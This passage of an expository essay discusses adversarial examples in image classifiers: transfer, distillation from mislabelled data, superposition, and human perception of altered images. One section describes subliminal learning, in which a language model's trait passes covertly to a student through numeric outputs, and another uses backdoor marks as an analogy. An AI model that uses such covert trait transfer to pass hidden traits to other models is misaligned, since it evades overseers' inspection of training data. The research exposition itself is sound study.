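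All the networks in the experiment were also ResNet-18s, so a fault common to that architecture would have transferred between them just as a feature of the photographs does. The ten-network term would have removed the fault just as effectively.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile features on any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (−1) or all white (1), apart from random noise that moves each value by at most 0.1. A simple linear rule can tell the two kinds apart perfectly, even if an attacker moves every value by up to 0.9.

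Nakkiran mislabelled about 10 per cent of 10,000 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the full set until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image.

To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to answer "black" for that image and "white" for nearby white images. If an image has 3,072 values with independent noise, two white images typically lie about 4.5 apart in Euclidean distance, while a white and a black image lie about 111 apart. To fit the wrong labels, the network's answers therefore have to change much more abruptly than the task requires, which leaves correctly labelled images vulnerable too. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the images, the network was robust.

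This vulnerability is a by-product of training, and the rule behind it also resembles grue. The network in effect classifies white squares as white except near certain training examples, much as "grue" makes an exception for emeralds that nobody examined before *t*. This case proves that adversarial examples can arise without fragile features, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary image classifiers' vulnerability comes from wrong labels and overfitting.

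### What a transferred attack has in common with its source

Even when an attack does transfer, the two networks need not work in the same way inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with a simple pair of networks. Suppose the first computes a score

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

where φ(*x*) (phi) is a list of internal values and *w* is a list of weights. The second network uses the internal values *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give every image the same score, and any change to the pixels affects both scores equally.

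Adding the same change δ directly to the internal values of both networks changes the first score by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · (*Q*δ), which usually differ. If *Q* is a random rotation and there are 512 internal values, the best such attack on the first network has on average about 3.5 per cent as much effect on the second, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that, among ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, attacks on the pixels transferred but attacks on the internal values mostly did not.

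Transfer is thus evidence that networks respond similarly to small changes in an image, but not that they contain matching internal parts. Similar responses may be enough for networks to share a feature under the broad definition.

Attacks can also transfer when the pattern they alter is not predictive. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that attacks exploit this interference and transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. In its experiments, 98 per cent of attacks transferred when all the features in the data were correlated in a common pattern, 33 per cent when they were correlated in pairs, and 5 per cent when they were uncorrelated. On this account, the data lead separate networks to develop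 the same interference. The agreement between networks would still come from the data, but the perturbation need not be a sign of any class.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with ordinary networks, especially to other adversarially trained networks. It suggests that adversarially trained networks share more of the features that people find meaningful. A high rate of transfer could therefore come from features that people can see, not only from fragile ones.

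### Learning from another network's mistakes

In the experiments on relabelled images, the new networks learned from adversarial perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, and it reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on the test set. Wallace then ran it on all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled, with the wrong labels it had given them. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set.

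Wallace's explanation is *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. A half-trained network's mistakes are not random, so they carry information about what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label may learn the same association, and will often be right.

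Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used it to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.04 per cent of handwritten digits. The figure rose to 94.5 per cent when Wallace rescaled the clothing images to have the same average and variance as the digits.

Distillation can also copy a rule that reflects no regularity in the data. Wallace scattered 32 points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to fit all of them. Wallace then moved each point just far enough to change the network's answer and trained a second network on the moved points with the new, wrong labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points, where guessing would average 16. Since the labels were random, the second network had recovered part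 of what the first had memorised.

Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised, but the CIFAR-10 test photographs were new to both networks. The second network must therefore have learned something predictive from the first. Because Wallace used unaltered photographs, this could have been something as visible as a green background.

Engstrom and colleagues did not dispute that useful features could be copied, but replied that Nakkiran's images refute the remaining alternative, that a new network needs only enough examples of the old network's outputs. If that were so, the new network should have learned equally well from Nakkiran's set, where the labels also match the target network's outputs, but it scored 2.5 per cent. They added that other researchers had earlier failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on images of random noise.

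This reply succeeds against the claim that any large enough collection of a network's answers will teach a new network what the first one learned. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a new network copies whichever responses it could easily have learned anyway. Nakkiran chose changes that exploit responses peculiar to one network, which a new network is unlikely to acquire. He also reinforced the true class, which gave the new network a strong rival rule to learn. The comparison shows that networks copy shared responses more readily than peculiar ones. It doesn't settle whether networks share those responses because of the photographs or because the networks are built alike.

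### Traits that pass between language models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case of learning from apparently meaningless data, this time in language models. They called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. Afterwards, the student often names owls as its favourite animal.

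Cloud and colleagues also ran a version with images, which is closer to Wallace's experiment. A student network learned to match a few spare outputs of a digit classifier on pictures of random noise, and then correctly classified more than half of a set of handwritten digits. This worked only if the two networks had the same starting weights.

The original explanation of subliminal learning required the teacher and student to share starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If the two models start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs can move its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved. The kind of output then hardly matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of the shared base model made the effect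 stronger. Noise creates accidental connections between unrelated things, so this result suggests that the trait is passed on partly through accidental connections that the teacher and student share.

Tang and colleagues tested how much a teacher and student must share by training pairs of small language models that differed in specific ways. For each student, they measured how much the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose compared with a control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The middle column below gives the proportion of students that scored higher than every control.

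| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

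A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, though it makes a large difference here. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. When students instead learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer for three animals in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8 per cent. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent,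 and its control scored 9.3 per cent.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on one training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, and Feng and colleagues found that this usually requires much more data. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest possible addition named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained.

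The strong form of subliminal learning, between models that share an architecture and starting weights, poorly explains the image results because Wallace's new networks started from fresh random weights and some of Ilyas and colleagues' networks had different architectures. The weaker form, between unrelated models, might still contribute. But unlike a student model's preference for owls, which can't be correct or incorrect, the image networks' labels for new photographs could be checked, and they were correct at rates well above chance.

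The language experiments weaken the inference that a pattern one network copies from another must also have its meaning outside those networks. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with independent random numbers that occurred as often as the numbers in its own answers. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Anyone could detect such a pattern by counting, so it is in the data. But its connection with an animal comes from how the models process both numbers and words, so networks can share a real pattern whose meaning exists only for them.

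### Features that help only one training method

All the image networks discussed so far learned from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li and colleagues, compares them with networks trained in three ways without labels. *Contrastive learning* makes two altered versions of a photograph, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to represent the two versions similarly and different photographs differently. *Masked image modelling* hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. A *diffusion model* learns to remove random noise from images.

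Li and colleagues built training sets meant to contain only robust features or only non-robust ones, using supervised networks to extract them. They trained each kind of network on these sets. For the methods that do not use labels, they then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal values, this time with labels. They measured accuracy on ordinary test photographs and defined

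relative usefulness = accuracy after training on one kind of feature ÷ accuracy after training on the original images

Dividing by the second figure keeps a feature from looking useless just because a method performs poorly on all images. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness under any of the four methods.

On CIFAR-10, this worst-case score was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.134 and 0.672. The 0.134 figure is uncertain because the paper also lists a score of 0.074 under contrastive learning, which is lower than its stated minimum. Under supervised learning, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645.

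Adversarial examples followed the same division, transferring well between supervised networks with three different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This result supports the paper's view that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. It also seriously challenges the argument from agreement, since five supervised architectures may be closer to one independent learner than to five.

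However, the comparison favoured the robust features. Li and colleagues reused the procedure that gives an unrelated photograph, perhaps of a truck, the features of a frog. They limited the change to 0.5 for the non-robust images but set no limit for the robust ones, so the non-robust "frog" still looks like a truck. A supervised network learns from the label that the truck is irrelevant, but a network trained to fill in missing patches will do much better by representing the truck than a faint trace of a frog. The linear classifier applied afterwards can use only what the network has kept, so a low score may mean that the training method did little to reward recording the pattern, not that the pattern was absent.

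Another experiment in the same paper partly avoids this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels and added them to images of random noise, which contained no visible objects with competing features. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive learning but only 18.71 per cent under supervised learning, even though the supervised network had the labels. This is good evidence that the two methods tend to learn different fragile patterns. The difference was smaller for features from masked image modelling, which gave 22.19 per cent under that method and 21.65 per cent under contrastive learning.

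The authors also found that how well an attack transfers depends partly on how it is set up. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51 to 70.31 per cent. A simpler attack, which just pushed the network's representation of the image away from the original, reduced it to 33.20 per cent, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78 per cent. The authors accept that the distinction between methods "is not absolute".

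### Whether a real feature must help every method

Li and colleagues defend their standard by analogy with a *backdoor*, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images of one class, such as frogs, so that a network associates the mark with the label. The mark predicts the label in the doctored images but isn't part of what makes something a frog. Requiring features to help several methods should exclude such marks, because a method that doesn't use labels isn't especially likely to learn the marks.

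But the requirement would exclude many real regularities for the same reason. Suppose a faint ring on the stem distinguishes a poisonous mushroom from an edible one. Someone who learns which mushrooms made people ill may notice the ring, while someone who only practises completing torn photographs of mushrooms may not, even though the ring is a real sign of poison.

Taking the lowest score makes this problem worse, because adding a method can lower a feature's score but never raise it. If a fifth method turned every photograph grey before training, features that depend on colour would score badly, but few people would conclude that green is unreal. Whether a feature counts as real therefore depends on which methods are on the list, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depended on the choice of vocabulary. Success across very different methods is good evidence that a pattern does not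 come from one of them, but failure under one method is much weaker evidence that the pattern is unreal.

Later comparisons fit the idea that each method has its own weaknesses. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked one supervised ResNet-50 and seven trained without labels, each with a linear classifier on top. The supervised network lost 55 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy. The others lost between 46 and 57 per cent, so learning without labels usually helped somewhat but did not remove the vulnerability. These results do not show whether the networks were vulnerable to the same changes.

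Adversarial examples can transfer between models trained in different ways when the models have a common origin. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) made adversarial examples with an open *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. The examples fooled models trained in quite different ways for four tasks, including image captioning. Some of these models used a different architecture to process images. The study attributes the transfer to overlapping non-robust features, probably due to similar earlier training on images paired with text. That makes the models less independent than their later training suggests, so their agreement is weaker evidence about photographs in general.

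Standard and adversarially trained networks also differ on ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that a standard network misclassified and an adversarially trained one got right. For a ResNet-50, they found 2,140 among 50,000, or 4.28 per cent, and the share was similar for other convolutional networks. They attribute these errors to fine patterns that mislead the standard network. Removing fine detail corrected up to 31.8 per cent of the errors, so this explanation may not cover them all.

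Different architectures were mostly misled by different photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of photographs in both, divided by the number in either, and it was typically below 0.15. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so even 0.15 would be more than chance but far from agreement. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges removed 738 of the ResNet-50's 2,140 photographs from the set and added 873 new ones. A pattern that misleads one architecture but not another, and often stops misleading it after a slight crop, is more likely to reflect how that network processes images than a regularity that people have missed.

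## Interference between features inside a network

One possible source of vulnerability inside a network is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change how the network reads one feature by making small changes to many others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, and papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that it helps explain adversarial examples in general.

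### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually assume that the layer stores each feature as a direction in this space. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the list with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect one another's readings, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions.

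Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features, such as fur, wheels and feathers. It can use three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.866), feathers = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If an image contains the features in amounts *a*, *b* and *c*, the reading for fur is

*a* − 0.5*b* − 0.5*c*

Adding wheels to the picture therefore lowers the reading for fur, even though the amount of fur is the same. Researchers call this *interference*. A common network component called a ReLU can remove much of it by setting negative readings to zero.

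| Features present, each in the amount 1 | Readings for fur, wheels, feathers | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is present and fails completely when all three are, so it is worth using only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most images. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

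An attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the reading for fur and can change the three amounts by a total Euclidean distance of 0.3. Removing 0.3 of fur lowers the reading by 0.3. Removing 0.245 of fur and adding 0.122 each of wheels and feathers covers the same distance but lowers the reading by 0.367.

The gain is small with three features but grows with their number. Suppose the target feature overlaps with a thousand others, with dot products of 0.1 or −0.1. In an ordinary image only a few of the thousand are present, and their effects partly cancel. An attacker can change each of them by 0.01 in the direction that raises the target reading. Together these changes add 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as the target feature adds when fully present. The whole change covers a distance of only about 0.32.

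Elhage and colleagues tested their networks with attacks up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They point out that more training data might not help, because packing the features together can be the best solution even with unlimited data. This differs from overfitting, which more data usually reduces.

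### Toy networks and a ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10 per cent of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. Superposition and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. But vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so it depends on the arrangement of features as well as their number.

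They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at a given level of sparsity, and their features overlapped half as much on average. Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they needed attacks as large as 80 per cent of the input's length to remove it entirely.

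Nobody can list all the features of a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features in a large learned collection. They applied autoencoders to several ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more autoencoder features than normal images did, averaging 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network.

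The evidence from the ResNet-18s is indirect. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the autoencoder's error. But if a robust network's activity varies in fewer directions, an autoencoder would reconstruct it more accurately even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

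Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a more mixed result with another measure. They worked out each autoencoder feature's share *p* of the total activity and calculated an effective number of features,

*F* = exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features (*F* = 4). If one has 97 per cent of the activity and the others have 1 per cent each, *F* is about 1.2. Adversarial training tended to reduce *F* when the task was hard or the network narrow, and to increase it when the task was easy or the network wide. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the number of effective features by up to half in early layers and increased it up to fourfold in deep layers.

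This result counts against any general rule that robust networks store fewer features. Bereska and colleagues go further and say it contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. That is too strong, because *F* measures how evenly a network uses its features, not how much their directions overlap.

### How correlations in the data shape interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make a more limited claim in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the revised version of the 2025 paper on interference and transfer. They hold that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

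In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct answer after each attack and exclude changes that had really altered it. The network compresses the inputs into a few numbers with a matrix *W*, then scores each class by a dot product with that class's direction. To raise the score of class *t* relative to class *s* as much as possible, an attacker should change the input in the direction

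δ ∝ *W*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)

where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the directions of the two classes. The attacks that a standard search found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since a gradient-based attack on a linear network would roughly follow the formula with or without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, likewise note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

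The control experiments are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. The number of classes alone does not explain this drop, because a network with five dimensions still reached 87.2 per cent on ten classes.

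The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. If the features are uncorrelated, many arrangements work equally well, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Strong correlations leave essentially one good arrangement, apart from rotations, which preserve all dot products and therefore the best attack. For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements of separate networks averaged 0.18 with uncorrelated data, 0.47 with correlated pairs and 0.92 with a correlation pattern across all the classes. The share of attacks that transferred also rose across these three cases.

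Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They compressed each network's output to between two and ten numbers just before it scored the ten classes, then used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. In one example, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

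| Dimensions before the class scores | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well in the narrowest network. Stevinson and colleagues also found that accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent as the number of dimensions increased, while accuracy under attack stayed low. They conclude that a general lack of capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability.

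But the same figures create a problem for the interference account. The average overlap fell by four fifths between the narrowest and widest networks, yet attacks spoiled about 80 per cent of the narrowest network's correct answers and about 85 per cent of the widest's. Overlap between the final class directions therefore can't be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it.

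The explanation of transfer may also apply only in some cases. When the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, it labelled CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of the class directions varied randomly between training runs. They suggest that their other networks shared an arrangement because they all had difficulty distinguishing the same pairs of classes.

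### Why adversarial training might leave less to pack

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to explain the result that Gorton and Lewis found in toy networks. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space.

Elimadi again used 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features stood for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity, from 78 to 90 per cent. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

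The result is clear, but the design makes it almost inevitable, because a network gains little by storing a value that an attacker can set at will. The attacker could move an input by a tenth of the average input length, which is about 0.9 at the highest sparsity. A weak feature's value is never above 0.2, so the attacker can completely override it. A strong feature has a value of about 5.7 when present, and the same attack changes it by only a sixth.

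The networks also had to reproduce their inputs rather than label them, so the weak features were not "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi accepts that the match with real non-robust features is approximate, and chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made the networks drop more features. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in deep layers, which suggests that it isn't the whole explanation in larger networks.

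### Patterns in the data and overlaps in the network

Elimadi proposes that the photographs contain faint but useful features, that ordinary training packs these in with the others, and that adversarial training removes them. This proposal uses the interference account to complete the data-based one.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness only in terms of the feature, the data and the permitted changes, so under their definition it cannot depend on how a network stores the feature. The two groups therefore disagree about what makes a feature fragile, even if both mechanisms operate.

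Each mechanism can also make a classifier fragile on its own. The example with two clouds of points involved only two measurements and no superposition, yet the best rule was fragile. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, no class had fainter evidence than the others, and attacks succeeded only when the classes were crowded together. For photographs, it is still unknown how much each mechanism contributes.

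The networks that learned from mislabelled images are the hardest case for an explanation based on interference alone. If an attack makes a cat look like a deer to one network by slightly changing many unrelated features, it is unclear why a new network trained on the result should recognise real deer. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The arithmetic partly supports this, because the best attack on a reading also changes the target feature. In the example with fur, wheels and feathers, the change in fur makes up two thirds of the attack's squared length. With a thousand overlapping features, the target feature's share is only about an eleventh, but a new network that arranges its features similarly might also learn from the rest. None of the three papers tests this by repeating the relabelling experiment in networks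 whose superposition the researchers control.

Interference is also consistent with attacks that fool only one network, since these could exploit overlaps specific to that network. But the best evidence for this account comes from networks with one compressed layer and features that the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks. Their caution seems right, given how little robustness changed in the vision transformers.

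### Real features and misleading readings

If interference causes an adversarial example, the stored features may all be real. Fur and wheels can both predict labels on new photographs, and the network can be right to use both. But the way it stores them makes it detect some fur in an image that has only wheels. This differs from projecting "grue", a bad predicate, because fur and wheels are good predicates that the network detects incorrectly.

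This way of separating real features from by-products assumes that we can tell which directions are features. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but objected that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. They also did not want to limit features to properties that people understand, since a network might discover a chemical structure that nobody has described. They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron.

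Goodman's reply to the objection about time also applies here. Someone who starts with the sum and the difference can define "cat" by adding them and halving the result, and "cat" then looks like the mixture. Sparsity gives a reason to prefer "cat" and "car". If cats and cars each appear independently in 5 per cent of images, "cat" is zero in 95 per cent of them, but the sum is zero in only about 90 per cent. However, sparsity cannot distinguish "green" from "grue", because the two are equally sparse in all the data anyone has before *t*.

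## Human responses to adversarial images

Buckner calls non-robust features "non-natural in the Quinean sense", meaning that they lie outside the sense of similarity that people inherit. Buckner's reason is that adversarial attacks, by definition, change a network's classification of an image but not a person's. But only experiments can show whether a pattern affects people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had already rejected that definition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, so people may notice the change or even make the same mistake.

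The claim that people "fail to see" these features can mean three things. A feature may be too faint for people to detect. They may detect it but not use it to identify the object, as when they ignore a watermark on a photograph of a horse. Or it may influence their choice without their being able to report that it did. An experiment can test detection by asking people whether an image has been altered, and test use by altering a feature and checking whether they identify the object differently. Showing that people use a feature without being able to report it requires both tests, preferably with the same people.

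### Noticing that an image has changed

Some perturbations are undetectable simply because they are so small. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the perturbation that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon was smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that such cases reveal little about how people recognise objects, because the screen may be unable to display the change or the eye unable to detect it.

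Larger changes are often visible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had an adversarial perturbation. People did poorly when each colour value could change by up to 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They identified most of the altered images at a limit of 4, and over 80 per cent at a limit of 8, a common limit in robustness tests.

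The threshold at which people notice alterations depends on the attack method and the test. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared altered and unaltered photographs of faces side by side. They performed at chance at a limit of 4 and were right 60.8 per cent of the time at a limit of 8. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged 42 per cent of altered images even at a limit of 16.

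These three studies bear only on whether people can detect that an image has been changed. Someone who notices faint speckles on a photograph of a cat has not necessarily detected the pattern that makes a network classify the image as a deer.

### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone asked people to "think like a machine" and guess how a network had labelled an image. They recruited about 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for an eighth, and set no time limit. Five of the experiments used *fooling images*, which are artificial patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first, people saw 48 of these patterns and chose between the network's label and a random label from another pattern. They chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of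 participants matched the network's label more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this last figure makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on one of the 48 images on average. The measure counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as agreeing, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. By that standard, about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network matched.

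| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the network's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static: match a label to one of eight | 29.0% | 12.5% |
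| Altered handwritten digits: nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, an average agreement of 10 per cent is nearly five times chance, but it still means people disagreed with the network on about 43 of the 48 patterns. Agreement also varied widely across patterns. One pattern simply looked like a chain-link fence, while on 21 others people matched the network no better than chance.

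Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each. One used ten patterns and offered people the network's label alongside three alternatives that might also fit. For a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random. The network was more than 99 per cent confident in its labels even with a thousand to choose from. In another experiment, the researchers made new static-like patterns from random noise, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

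Another experiment used 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose between this label and competing alternatives, they picked it slightly less often than chance, so patterns that transfer between networks need not transfer to people. However, people were likely to prefer the alternatives, because the researchers had removed patterns that looked like real examples of the labelled class and had picked the alternatives with the help of labels that other people had suggested for the same patterns.

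Both groups' results suggest that people detect many of these features but do not normally use them to identify an object. The orange curve, for example, is easy to see. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. If a network must always choose a label, its output cannot reflect this difference. Dujmović and colleagues likewise describe features that "humans can see but ignore". For the static-like patterns, it is less clear whether people missed the relevant features or saw them and found them meaningless.

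Fooling images are also quite different from the slightly altered photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used in their experiments. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the panda photograph, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks could mislead people who saw an image only briefly. They made each perturbation using ten networks together, and added a layer to each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Colour values could change by up to 32 steps. People could notice such changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original object. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat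 and dog.

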